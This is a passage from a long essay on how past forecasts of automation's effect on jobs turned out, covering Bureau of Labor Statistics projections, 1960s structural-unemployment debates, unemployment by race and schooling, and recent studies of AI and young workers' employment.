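| Service workers' share | 13.2% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Farm share | 6.3% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Manufacturing jobs | 17.3 million | 19.7 million | 18.3 million |
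| Construction jobs | 3.1 million | 4.2 million | 3.5 million |
| Government jobs | 9.6 million | 14.8 million | 14.7 million |

The projected job total was 4.6% too high and the manufacturing figure nearly 8% too high, but 1975 was the worst year of a recession. Manufacturing employed 20.2 million people in 1973 and 20.1 million in 1974, slightly more than the Bureau expected. The Bureau said that 1975 represented any year in the mid-1970s in which its assumptions held. No year met them, because the annual unemployment rate never fell below 4.9% in the 1970s. The two job totals therefore get no score under the rule for conditional forecasts.

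As a rough correction, if 3% of the actual 1975 labour force had been unemployed, 89.8 million people would have had jobs. That is about a million more than the Bureau projected, mainly because more women went out to work than it expected. The Commission's assumption that "neither public opinion nor our public officials" would allow demand to grow slowly again was also a forecast, and it was wrong.

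The forecast of what kinds of work people would do depended less on the recession, and it was close. The Bureau missed the white-collar share by 1.5 points and the other three groups' shares by less than one. It deserves only modest credit, because a straight line drawn through the white-collar shares of 1947 and 1964 gives about 50% for 1975, closer than the Bureau's forecast.

Individual occupations were much harder to project. Bureau economists later checked a slightly revised set of projections for the same year, with a total of 87.2 million. The census had since changed its list of occupations, so they could compare only 76 of 162. *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999) reports that the Bureau missed the actual size of these occupations by 20.8% on average and got the direction of change right for 64 of them, or 84%.

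The 84% score overstates the Bureau's skill, because 60 of the 76 occupations grew. A forecaster who predicted growth for every occupation would have scored 79%. The Bureau was right about 59 of the 60 that grew but only 5 of the 16 that declined. It missed the declines of machinists, locomotive engineers, power station operators and telephone operators, among others. Its worst error was on plasterers, whose number it expected to rise from 50,000 to 61,000. Instead, the number fell to about 26,000.

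The next set of projections was no better. Carey and Kasunic, in *Evaluating the 1980 projections of occupational employment*, found that the projections had an average error of 22.4% and missed 12 of 18 declines. Extending past trends in a straight line would have come closer for 46 of their 64 occupations, although the Bureau did slightly better when they gave large occupations more weight. Rosenthal, who ran the Bureau's projections office, found no improvement over time. In the set for 1984 to 1995, his colleagues expected only 39 of 500 occupations to shrink, and he wrote that there seemed to be "a reluctance to project employment declines". In the set for 1996 to 2006, they expected 125 to shrink.

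One test suggests that the errors came from the projected staffing shares, or how employers would divide each industry's work among different kinds of worker. Bureau economists replaced the projected size of each industry in the 1975 projections with its actual size in 1974, which should have removed any error about what the country would buy. The average error for occupations stayed at about 16%. New technology changes staffing shares, and the Bureau had little evidence for them beyond the 1950 and 1960 censuses.

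### Farms, mines and factories

Farming is the clearest case of a weak response in demand, because Americans did not eat much more when food became cheaper to grow. According to the Commission, farm productivity grew by 5.7% a year between 1947 and 1964, while farm output grew by only 1.4% a year, more slowly than the population. At those rates, the hours of work needed fall by half in 17 years. The average farm worker's year also became about 11% shorter, which spread the remaining work over more people. Together, these figures imply a fall of about 44% in the number of farm workers. The number actually fell by 42%, from 8.2 million to 4.8 million. The Bureau expected the decline to continue more slowly and projected 3.5 million farm workers for 1975, but there were 2.9 million.

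The number of coal miners, who are often cited as victims of automation, fell by 46% between 1947 and 1954. But over the same period, output of soft coal, the main kind, fell from about 631 million tons to 392 million as railways switched to diesel and households to oil and gas. That drop would have cut employment by 38% even if output per miner had not changed. Miners were also working fewer days a year, so annual output per miner understates the gain from machinery.

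Machines mattered far more to coal employment in the next fifteen years. By 1969 soft-coal output had recovered to about 560 million tons, but the industry employed only about 125,000 people, compared with 227,000 in 1954. Kennedy was right in 1962 that coal might suffer even in a growing economy. In 2023 about 45,000 American miners dug nearly 580 million tons. A 1947 forecast that the country would mine almost as much coal with about a tenth of the miners would have been right, but it would have taken some seventy years to come true.

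Manufacturing employment, by contrast, fell and then recovered. It dropped from 17.5 million in 1953 to 15.9 million in the recession of 1958, and was still only 16.3 million in 1961. Howard Bowen, the Commission's chairman, noted in early 1966 that there were 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War. Total manufacturing employment rose to 20.2 million in 1969 and 21 million in 1979, although to many people the earlier losses had looked like the start of a permanent decline.

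Manufacturing's share of payroll employment fell from 35% in 1953 to 23% in 1979 because other employers were growing faster. The large drop in the number of factory jobs came much later. It fell by almost a fifth, from 17.3 million in 2000 to 13.9 million in 2007, according to the federal table *Manufacturing Industries—Employment by Industry*. Besides automation, imports from China contributed to the decline. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated in 2013 that these imports explained about a quarter of the fall in factory employment between 1990 and 2007. A forecaster who expected fewer factory workers in 1955 was therefore right about the decline, but it came several decades later and partly for a different reason.

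### Offices, banks and elevators

Computers could already handle payrolls, bills and ledgers in the 1950s, but clerical employment kept growing. The number of clerical workers rose from 10.7 million in 1964 to 15.1 million in 1975, half a million more than the Bureau had projected for the Commission, and to 18.1 million in 1980. There were 5 million stenographers, typists and secretaries in 1980, almost 400,000 more than the Bureau had forecast.

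The Bureau then grew more cautious. It projected that clerical employment would grow by only 11% between 1984 and 1995, but it grew by 21%. In *Evaluating the 1995 occupational employment projections*, Veneri (1997) attributed the low forecast to the effect the Bureau expected from computerised office equipment. The equipment spread, and many clerical occupations stagnated or declined, but several large ones, such as bill collectors, grew faster than expected. But employers cut back on typists more than the Bureau had foreseen, as Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri found in *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections*. In the Bureau's later surveys of employers, office and administrative jobs fell from about 23 million in 2000 to fewer than 19 million in 2023. Some people in 1960 had expected a long fall in office employment, and it came about forty years later.

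The number of bank tellers grew and then declined within two generations. There were 127,000 tellers in 1960. The Bureau expected 263,000 in 1975, but there were 350,000. Carey and Kasunic observed that tellers and cashiers both far outgrew their forecasts at a time when people were talking about a "cashless society". The teller forecast was too low mainly because banking grew much faster than the Bureau had expected.

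Cash machines spread from the 1970s onwards and took over the teller's most common task. A typical city branch could then run with about 13 tellers instead of 20. Branches became cheaper to operate, so banks opened more of them, and the remaining tellers spent more time selling loans and accounts. The number of tellers rose from roughly 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Later, customers began to bank by phone and had less reason to visit a branch, even for the tasks cash machines had left to tellers. By 2024 the number of tellers had fallen to about 350,000, the same as in 1975.

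Automatic controls could do all of an elevator operator's work, which was to open and close the doors, start and stop the car, and bring it level with the floor. About 90,000 Americans held the job in 1950. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* notes that an automatic elevator existed by 1900 but that people took five decades to become comfortable with it. Once they did, cheaper rides could not save the operators, because extra rides needed no operator. Higher demand from lower prices protects an occupation only while some part of the work still needs a person.

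### Occupations lost and kinds of work gained

Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, looked for occupations in the 1950 census that had disappeared by 2010 and found that elevator operator was the only one lost largely to automation. According to Fox News, the list had 270 occupations, of which 32 had disappeared for lack of demand and five because their technology was obsolete. With elevator operators also gone, 232 remained. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) gives boardinghouse keepers as an example of lost demand and telegraph operators as an example of obsolescence.

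This count supports the claim that, for sixty years, automation hardly ever removed every task in an occupation. People often quote it to show that automation is harmless, but it treats an occupation as surviving however few people still do the work. The number of railway firemen, listed in the Bureau's tables as locomotive engineers' helpers, fell from 41,600 in 1960 to 10,500 in 1975 after railways switched to diesel engines, which have no fire to tend. The number of weavers halved over the same years. The count also depends on judgments about which occupations disappeared through automation and which through obsolescence. A telegraph operator whose customers now use the telephone, for example, has also lost the job to a machine.

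Bessen also found that, since 1980, occupations that use computers had grown faster than others, partly by taking work from other occupations. Graphic designers with desktop publishing software, for example, took over much of the work of typesetters. The Bureau had predicted the decline in typesetters almost exactly, projecting 155,000 for 1975 when the actual number was 154,000.

New kinds of work offset many of these losses. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin, Salomons and colleagues (2024) compared the lists of job titles that the Census Bureau uses to classify people's answers, decade by decade from 1940. They estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940, such as mental-health counsellor, conference planner and wind turbine technician.

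This seems at odds with Bessen's 232 surviving occupations because the two studies divide jobs more or less finely. Bessen counted a few hundred broad occupations, while Autor and his co-authors used tens of thousands of narrow titles, many of them specialities within an old profession. A surgeon in a new speciality counts as new work in Autor's study but as part of an old occupation in Bessen's. The 60% is therefore not an estimate of how many people would have been jobless without new inventions.

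Autor and his co-authors also matched job titles to the text of patents, to separate inventions that help workers do their jobs from those that do the work instead. Employment grew in occupations exposed to the first kind and shrank in those exposed to the second. Automating inventions caused larger losses after 1980 than in the four decades before, but helpful inventions did not bring larger gains. Forecasters in the 1960s were therefore writing when the balance favoured workers more than it later did.

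The Bureau's method left little room for new work, because its economists could project only the occupations already on their list. It also tended to underestimate fast-growing occupations, with projections too low for 14 of the 15 fastest-growing in the 1975 set and all 15 in the 1980 set. Employment of psychologists, social workers and personnel officers grew far more than forecast. Bishop and Carter (1991) recalled in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?* that by the early 1980s some analysts were using the Bureau's figures to predict that low-skilled jobs would grow faster than skilled ones. The Bureau expected 18% growth from 1980 to 1990 both for professional specialists and for craft, machine and labouring jobs combined. Professional specialist jobs grew by 37% and the manual jobs by 1%.

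### Forecasts since 2013

The Bureau erred by expecting shrinking occupations to survive. The best-known forecast of the 2010s could lead readers to make the opposite error. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning researchers to judge whether 70 occupations could be fully automated, then trained a statistical model on the answers. They used the model to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated, based on nine features such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. Occupations with a probability above 70% counted as high-risk. Frey and Osborne wrote that these jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two".

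"The Future of Employment" estimated which jobs could be automated, not how many would disappear, though many newspapers read its 47% figure as a forecast of job losses. On that reading, the forecast runs to 2033 and has started badly. American payroll employment grew from about 136 million in 2013 to 159 million in 2025. Some of the occupations rated most at risk did shrink. The number of telemarketers, given a 99% probability of automation, fell by more than half. But accountants and auditors, at 94%, grew from about 1.1 million in 2012 to 1.4 million in 2023, and heavy truck drivers, at 79%, grew from about 1.6 million to 2 million.

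One problem is that the researchers rated whole occupations. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) repeated the analysis for the OECD, an association of mostly rich countries, using surveys of what individual workers do. Most people in the high-risk occupations also did some tasks that were hard to automate, and the estimated share of American jobs at high risk dropped from 47% to 9%. Neither estimate accounts for how buyers respond to lower prices, so neither can be used to forecast employment.

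Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a more precise forecast at a conference in Toronto in 2016. He said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. His advice assumed that radiologists would no longer be needed once software read scans better than they did, and that assumption proved wrong. The number of radiologists treating patients in Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, rose from about 31,000 in 2014 to 36,000 in 2023. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology, about 1,200.

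Besides reading scans, radiologists decide which scans to order, talk to other doctors and carry out procedures. Doctors also kept ordering more scans. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only of image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His forecast for image analysis should be tested separately against what the software can do. His advice about training was wrong, because a student who followed it in 2016 would have stayed out of a profession that was short of people in 2025.

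Software developers are now the most closely watched occupation because AI does so much of the coding. The Bureau counted about 1.5 million developers, testers and quality analysts in 2019 and 1.9 million in 2023, and the number stayed level in 2024. Besides AI, possible causes of the weak hiring after 2022 include higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The 2024 figure predates the coding agents of 2025 and 2026, so it does not show how they have affected the occupation.

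Wages are most of the cost of writing custom software, so if AI doubles a developer's output, the price could fall by nearly half. Many businesses still do by hand what a program could do, which suggests that demand would grow strongly as the price fell, perhaps as demand for cloth did when people owned few clothes. Developer employment could then hold up or grow. It could fall instead if buyers want less extra software than developers hope, or if AI agents also take over the remaining tasks, such as working out what the customer needs and checking that the result is safe to use. In the second case, automation would replace developers as it replaced elevator operators.

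The Bureau forecasts that the combined group will grow by 15% between 2024 and 2034, while computer programmers, a separate and much smaller occupation of about 121,000 people, will shrink by 6%. In its projections for 1975 and 1980, the Bureau missed by an average of 11% and 10% for occupations with more than 600,000 workers, so 15% growth is only a little outside its usual error. For occupations of 100,000 to 300,000 workers, it missed by an average of 16% and 26%, far more than the 6% fall it expects for programmers. When it predicted a decline in those projections, the actual decline was usually steeper.

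## Who bore the cost: skill, race, age and place

Unemployment averaged 5.2% in 1964. The rate was 9.6% for nonwhite workers, most of whom were Black, about 16% for teenagers, and 1.5% for college graduates. Structuralists thought such gaps were widening, largely because of automation. If they were right, some people could stay unemployed through an ordinary boom even when the national rate was low.

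### Killingsworth's twist and the Commission's queue

Charles Killingsworth, a labour economist at Michigan State University, made the most careful case for this view. He argued that technology and other changes since the war had "twisted" the demand for labour. Farm employment had collapsed while education, health care and research had grown, so employers wanted fewer people with little schooling and more people with a lot of it. Each generation was staying in school longer, but Killingsworth thought workers' schooling was not keeping up with demand. As evidence, he cited a rise in unemployment among less-educated workers and a fall among better-educated ones.

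Killingsworth therefore doubted that the 1964 tax cut could do what its advocates promised. The President's Council of Economic Advisers predicted that it would bring unemployment down to 4% and help teenagers, Black workers and the less skilled most. Killingsworth expected the biggest gains to go to people who were already doing well. He thought employers would run short of skilled workers while unemployment was still a little below 5%, and that pushing unemployment lower would cause inflation. He still supported the tax cut, but called it a one-legged ladder because the government was spending so little on training. In Killingsworth, Lester and colleagues' *Comments on "The Concept of Job Vacancies in a Dynamic Theory"* (1966), he complained that critics thought a true structuralist had to believe that vacant jobs outnumbered the unemployed. Most structuralists who had published their views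 did not believe this.

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution quoted Labor Secretary Wirtz's warning that people without the right skills faced "exclusion on a permanent basis" and might become a "human slag heap". Wirtz had also said that new machines had the skills of a high school graduate. The committee reasoned that anyone competing with such machines would need at least a diploma, and said that up to 30% of students were likely to drop out of high school during the 1960s.

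In 1965 more than 42% of the adult labour force, or roughly 30 million people, had not finished high school. Unemployment among those with the least schooling was about 6%, so people could clearly still get jobs without a diploma. That figure does not refute a forecast about later decades, because Wirtz was talking about new machines, which would take years to replace the old ones. But his warning is too vague to score, because he gave no date and no number of people.

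The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress pictured the labour market as a queue, with the workers most attractive to employers at the front. Employers hire from the front, and total spending determines how far down the line they go. Ability, schooling, race, sex and age all affect a person's place, whether or not they matter for the job. A diploma moves its holder forward, but if everyone gets one, the order of the queue and the number of jobs stay the same.

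The Commission's members thought this could explain the widening gap without any twist in demand. The share of adult workers who had finished high school rose from 43.3% in 1952 to 57.5% in 1965, so people without a diploma had more competitors ahead of them. With many applicants for each job, employers could also use schooling as a convenient filter. Richard Lester, a Princeton economist who contributed to the same set of comments, explained that large firms might do so even for simple work because they hired at the bottom and promoted by seniority, and so chose recruits for the jobs those people might hold decades later. Of 82 manufacturers surveyed around Trenton, New Jersey, in 1952, four-fifths filled all or most of their higher jobs from within.

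Both accounts predict high unemployment among the least educated in a slump, but only the queue account implies that these workers should gain most when spending rises.

### The test of 1965

For a year after the tax cut, Killingsworth seemed to be winning the argument. He told a congressional hearing in April 1965 that unemployment had fallen only from 5.4% to 4.8%, that the teenage rate had stayed at 14.5%, and that the Black rate had risen from 205% to 210% of the white rate. The hearing record, U.S. Congress' *1965 Manpower Report of the President* (1965), also contains his argument with three other economists. Nat Weinberg of the auto workers' union said that employers in the Second World War had broken complicated jobs into simpler ones and trained new people because high demand made it profitable. Killingsworth replied that the government had paid for an enormous programme of training,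 recruitment and relocation.

Garth Mangum, the Commission's executive secretary, thought both were partly right. Employers desperate for workers would redesign jobs and hire people regardless of age or colour, but would also bid against one another for the most attractive workers, pushing up wages and prices. The real disagreement was about how low unemployment could go before inflation became a serious problem.

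Killingsworth's forecast for the tax cut proved wrong in 1965. According to the Commission, unemployment fell that year from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8% to 4.1% among those who had stopped at high school, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. The least educated also had the largest proportional fall, 22% compared with 7% for graduates. The overall rate was 4.1% at the end of the year, well below the floor he had predicted, and consumer prices had risen by less than 2%.

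Killingsworth (1979), in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks*, gave his reply. Unemployment had fallen by 2.1 points between early 1964 and its low of 3.3% in 1969, and he attributed 1.6 of those points to causes other than the tax cut:

| Cause | Effect on the 1969 rate |
|---|---|
| The war took young men into the forces and led others to enrol in college | 0.9 points |
| Officials began counting people on some government programmes as employed in 1965, and the programmes grew | 0.5 points |
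| Officials changed the definitions again in 1967 | 0.2 points |

Without these, he concluded, the rate would not have fallen below about 4.9%, which is almost exactly what he had forecast.

Correcting for the changes in definition is fair, and few people who cite the 1960s do it. But adding back those 0.7 points raises the 1969 low only to 4.0%, the Council's target. Killingsworth's floor depends on the 0.9 points he assigned to the war. He called that estimate conservative, yet it is almost as large as it would be if every extra serviceman would otherwise have been unemployed. Employers who were short of workers in 1968 would surely have hired many of them.

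He also pointed out that the employment of less-educated men fell between 1965 and 1969, during a boom. A fall in their numbers alone would prove little, because better-educated young people were replacing older workers with little schooling as they retired. The share of workers with eight years of schooling or less had been dropping by more than a percentage point a year. At that pace, their number would have shrunk by about an eighth in four years even if everyone in the group who wanted a job had found one.

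Evidence on pay supports Killingsworth better. In 1992 the economists Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy found that American demand for college-educated workers had grown faster than demand for others throughout 1963–1987. Graduates' pay advantage shrank in the 1970s, when large numbers of them entered the labour market, and rose steeply in the 1980s, when their numbers grew more slowly. So demand had been shifting in the direction Killingsworth described, but in the 1960s a general boom still reached people with little schooling, whose pay suffered later.

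The two sides also agreed more on policy than their quarrel suggests. Killingsworth told Congress that 58,000 people had completed the training programme in 1964, about 1.5% of the average number unemployed, while the tax cut was worth $14 billion a year. He wanted the government to create jobs in poor neighbourhoods as aides to teachers, social workers and other professionals. Ten months later the Commission, which rejected his diagnosis, recommended 500,000 public jobs for the people employers would hire last, at an initial cost of about $2 billion.

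### Black unemployment

The Ad Hoc Committee wrote that Black Americans were the hardest hit of the groups that cybernation was driving out of the economy, and that their unemployment rates "cannot be expected to drop substantially".

| Year | All workers | White | Nonwhite | Nonwhite rate divided by overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 5.7% | 5.0% | 10.8% | 1.9 |
| 1964 | 5.2% | 4.6% | 9.6% | 1.8 |
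| 1969 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 6.4% | 1.8 |
| 1973 | 4.9% | 4.3% | 9.0% | 1.8 |
| 1975 | 8.5% | 7.8% | 13.8% | 1.6 |

The nonwhite unemployment rate fell by two-fifths in six years, so the forecast was wrong for the 1960s. But the committee was right that Black unemployment was regularly about twice white unemployment, and the boom barely changed that ratio. By 1975 the nonwhite rate was higher than when the committee wrote, and the rate for nonwhite teenagers had risen from 27% in 1964 to 37%. The rate for Black workers alone reached 19.5% in 1983. In 2023 it was 5.5%, compared with 3.3% for white workers.

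Killingsworth noticed that the gap had widened fairly recently. In 1947 and 1948 the Black unemployment rate was about 60% higher than the white rate, and by the mid-1950s it was more than double. He estimated that counting people who had given up looking for work would make the Black rate three times the white rate. The pattern did not fit the usual explanations. Black unemployment was lower in the South than in the North. Among workers with the least schooling, the Black rate was lower than the white rate or only a little above it, and the gaps were largest among people with a middling amount of schooling. The gaps were also much larger for people under 45 than for older workers.

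He concluded that neither weak demand, nor discrimination, nor a lack of schooling could explain the growing disadvantage. These facts also count against his own theory. If machines were shutting out the unskilled, the gap should have been widest among people with the least education. Discrimination seems a better explanation than he allowed. Lester observed that some managers would not place Black workers in jobs that led to promotion by seniority, and a high school diploma is worth most in those jobs. In the South, many poor farm workers counted as employed even when they had little to do.

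Machines still played a part, because farm mechanisation in one region contributed to unemployment in another years later. Bowen, the Commission's chairman, wrote that new farm technology, including the cotton picker, chemical fertilisers and insecticides, had pushed many Black families off the land and into cities. They arrived when growth was slow and factories were cutting the semi-skilled jobs they could qualify for.

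The Commission's members published two projections of nonwhite unemployment in 1975. If nonwhite workers kept the same share of jobs in each occupation as in 1964, their unemployment rate would be more than five times the overall rate, because the occupations they worked in were growing slowly. If they kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace, it would be about two and a half times the overall rate. The actual rate in 1975 was 1.6 times the overall rate.

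A modest difference in jobs accounts for the wide gap between the two projections. At the 3% overall unemployment rate that the Commission assumed, the first implies at least 15 unemployed people in every 100 nonwhite workers and the second about 7.5. An increase from 85 jobs to 92.5 is only 9%. When a projection subtracts one large number from another in this way, a small error in either can greatly change the result.

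Neither projection can be judged right or wrong, because neither condition held. Nonwhite workers moved into better jobs faster than before, and the share in white-collar work rose from about 16% in 1960 to 28% in 1970. Strong demand, longer schooling and the ban on job discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 all helped. The Commission's members had said that faster progress of this kind was necessary to close the gap. It kept the gap from widening as they had feared, but did not close it.

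They similarly projected that the position of people aged 14 to 24 would worsen unless employers hired more of them in each occupation. Employers did so, and unemployment at ages 20 to 24 was about 1.6 times the overall rate in both 1964 and 1975, although far more young people were looking for work in 1975.

### People who stopped looking for work

The Ad Hoc Committee estimated that more than eight million people wanted work and had none, twice the official number. It wrote that the number who had given up looking "increases continuously" and called their decision largely irreversible. As evidence it cited the participation rate, the share of the population that has a job or is looking for one, which had fallen from 59.4% in 1960 to 58.7% in 1963.

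The participation rate rose from that low to 67.1% in 2000 and was 62.6% in 2023, so the committee's claim was wrong as a forecast for the whole population. Women account for the rise. Among those aged 25 to 54, participation rose from about 45% in 1964 to 77% in 2023.

The committee was right about the direction of change among men of the same ages. Their participation rate fell from about 97% in the early 1960s to 94% in 1975 and 89% in 2023, with the largest falls among men with less schooling. But the decline took sixty years, whereas the committee had expected drastic consequences very soon.

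Killingsworth's twist is an obvious candidate for the cause, but Binder and Bound (2019) argue in *The declining labor market prospects of less-educated men* that the simplest version of it does not fit the data. In that version, employers want fewer less-educated men at any given wage, so their pay falls and some of them decide that work is no longer worth it. Binder and Bound found that the pay and participation of men without a college education did fall together, but they discuss two other explanations, that workers adjust slowly and at great cost when demand for them drops, and that fewer of these men now form stable families of their own. Falling demand for their labour may have caused some of the change in family life, but it is hard to blame all of it on machines.

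"Largely irreversible" was also too strong. The participation rate of men aged 25 to 54 rose by about one percentage point between 2014 and 2019, as unemployment fell, and it returned to its 2019 level after the pandemic. Strong demand for labor does bring back some people who have stopped looking for work, though it has reversed only a small part of the decline since the 1960s.

### Displaced workers and those who came after them

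Lester's account of promotion by seniority also explains why displacement hurt established workers so badly. A factory worker with twenty years' service had a place in line for promotion, protection from layoffs, longer holidays and a pension claim, and lost nearly all of these with the job. The Commission's members expected that displaced workers would probably lose rights and earn a lower wage even in good conditions, and later evidence supports them. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania whose employers had cut back sharply in the early 1980s. Six years after leaving, they were still earning about 25% less than before.

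According to the Commission, the worst cases were people with narrow skills in isolated places, such as coal miners in Appalachia. A miner who lost his job there competed with thousands of others for the few that remained, and his house had lost its value too. By 1965 Congress had funded several attempts to bring work to such areas, but Mangum reported that they had achieved little. Areas that lost factory work to Chinese imports after 2000 also struggled to recover. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in 2021 that employment in the worst-hit places was still depressed in 2019, partly because few people had moved away.

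The mechanisation of telephone exchanges makes it unusually easy to compare the workers a machine displaces with those who come after them. In the early twentieth century, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, which ran most of the national system, installed dial equipment in more than half of its network, which let callers connect local calls themselves.

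AT&T converted cities in different years, so Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could compare the jobs of young women in converted and unconverted cities. They also followed individual operators from one census to the next, using family trees to trace women who had changed their surnames when they married. Many operators would have left work to marry in any case, so the researchers needed operators in unconverted cities as a comparison to judge the machines' effect.

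Most telephone operator jobs disappeared from a city soon after it converted to dial service. Women who reached working age afterwards were still as likely to have jobs as those in other cities, because offices hired more secretaries and typists and restaurants hired more waitresses. But ten years after the conversion, the existing operators were less likely to be working than operators elsewhere, and those who did work were more often in lower-paid occupations. A forecaster who looked only at total employment among young women would have missed these losses.

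### Young workers and AI

Current evidence on AI suggests that young people are bearing the cost instead. Workers already in exposed jobs have mostly kept them, while young people are having more trouble getting hired. The best-known study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found in August 2025 that employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to others. A November 2025 revision raised the figure to 16%, and the newest version (2026), with data up to June 2026, puts it at 19%.

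These figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The researchers tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with, then compared employment in the more and less exposed occupations within each age group.

The 19% is the gap in employment growth between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of jobs lost. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths. From a starting level of 100, that leaves 89 against 110, which is 19% lower, so nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The earlier estimates of 13% and 16% used a different method, which allowed for changes at each firm. On the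 simpler measure behind the 19%, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by about four points in a year.

Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The researchers found that the drop came mainly from reduced hiring of young people. This is Snyder's "silent firing" again. Headcounts at these ages are well suited to detecting it because nearly everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had passed 25 by June 2026, so the group now consists almost entirely of recent recruits. The drop was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or growing where they use it more as an aid.

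Wirtz assumed schooling would protect people from machines. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest AI may be best at the knowledge people learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate brings to a job. Experienced workers also have knowledge that nobody has written down.

Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, rather than AI, could explain weak hiring of software developers, and perhaps of graduates in general. Remote work also made it easier to send tasks abroad. A firm that freezes hiring for any of these reasons will soon have fewer 22-year-olds and just as many 40-year-olds, so a drop in employment concentrated among young workers does not by itself show that AI is the cause. Recent graduates' unemployment also began to exceed the national rate around 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

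Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, found that interest rates affect employment generally but explain the fall in entry-level hiring poorly. The gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. It also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or allow for remote work.

However, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that the gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. They call their results early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

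The point about education raises the 1960s dispute again. Jobs exposed to AI are mostly graduate jobs, so a general glut of graduates could look like an effect of AI, just as a growing supply of high school graduates could have looked like an effect of automation then. But if AI replaces graduate work in particular, controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

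Evidence from other countries is also mixed. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked a survey of Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI to their pay records. They ruled out average effects of more than 1% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared. Their data end in 2024, before firms began to use the agents that can now finish a day's programming alone.

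Nobody has yet established whether young people who missed out on AI-exposed jobs found other work, as Feigenbaum and Gross did for the telephone. The growth in less exposed jobs suggests that many did, but total employment at ages 22 to 25 in the ADP firms was still about 2% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, while employment in every older group had grown. Some of the missing young people may be working for smaller firms, which the sample largely leaves out, or may have stayed in education.

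In 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Halving them in five years would require a fall of about 13% a year. On the simple measure, young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell by about 5% relative to other jobs in the year to June 2026. That is well below the required pace, though the forecast runs until 2030.

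## What machines can do and how fast they are used

Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs combines the claims that AI will become able to do the work and that employers will use it for that work within five years. Forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s often gave a single date for both kinds of claim. Scoring their forecasts requires finding out separately when a machine could do a job and when firms commonly used one.

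Some people at the time separated what machines could do from how fast they would be used. RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, published *What have computers to do with management?* in 1959. The paper's summary forecast that as programmers solved the technical problems, the choice between man and computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economic consequences.

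Five years later another RAND study, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), mixed forecasts of what would be available with forecasts of what would be widely used. Gordon and Helmer sent panels of experts four rounds of questionnaires and told them between rounds what the others had answered. The automation panel, about fifteen people, estimated the year by which each of 25 developments had an even chance of happening. For example, it estimated when a machine that could understand an IQ test and score above 150 would be available, and when robots that collected refuse and did housework would be in widespread use.

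The panel expected office automation to displace a quarter of the work force before automatic libraries could find and copy a document. The two developments ranked fifth and eighth by median forecast date. But computers were finding and printing library articles in the 1990s, when office employment was still close to its peak.

### What computers could do, and how many there were

In *Cybernation: The Silent Conquest* (1962), the social scientist Donald Michael gave a long list of what computers could already do. He wrote the pamphlet for a Californian think tank and coined the word "cybernation" in it. Computers analysed share portfolios, worked out the best mix of crops and livestock for a farm, and simulated the flight of aircraft that nobody had yet built. A checkers program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. The TransfeRobot, a $2,500 mechanical arm made by Snyder's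 company, oiled eight bearings in a clock in one second as it passed on a conveyor belt.

Parts of the list overstated what computers could do. Michael wrote that they could translate "tolerably if not perfectly", but in 1966 a government advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none was in prospect. The US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects, according to Muehlhauser (2016), a study of early AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy.

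Computers were also rare. The federal government, the industry's largest customer, had 10 in 1954, 531 in 1960 and 1,326 in 1963, according to *The Impact of ADP on the Future Managerial Environment* (Garrett, 1965), a US Army report on automatic data processing. The president of Honeywell, a computer maker, expected the total number installed to pass 20,000 in 1965. That would be about one computer for every 3,500 American jobholders.

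Most early users applied their computers to existing paperwork. Clerical costs fell by 10 to 25% in many cases, a useful but not revolutionary saving. Garrett recalled that people had once imagined an office where anyone could press a button and get an answer. Ten to fifteen years later, only programmers and operators could communicate with the machine, and several women worked full time punching cards for it. American businesses and government agencies were spending an estimated $2 billion a year on programs, some of which they had to discard whenever they switched to another make of computer.

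### The dated forecasts

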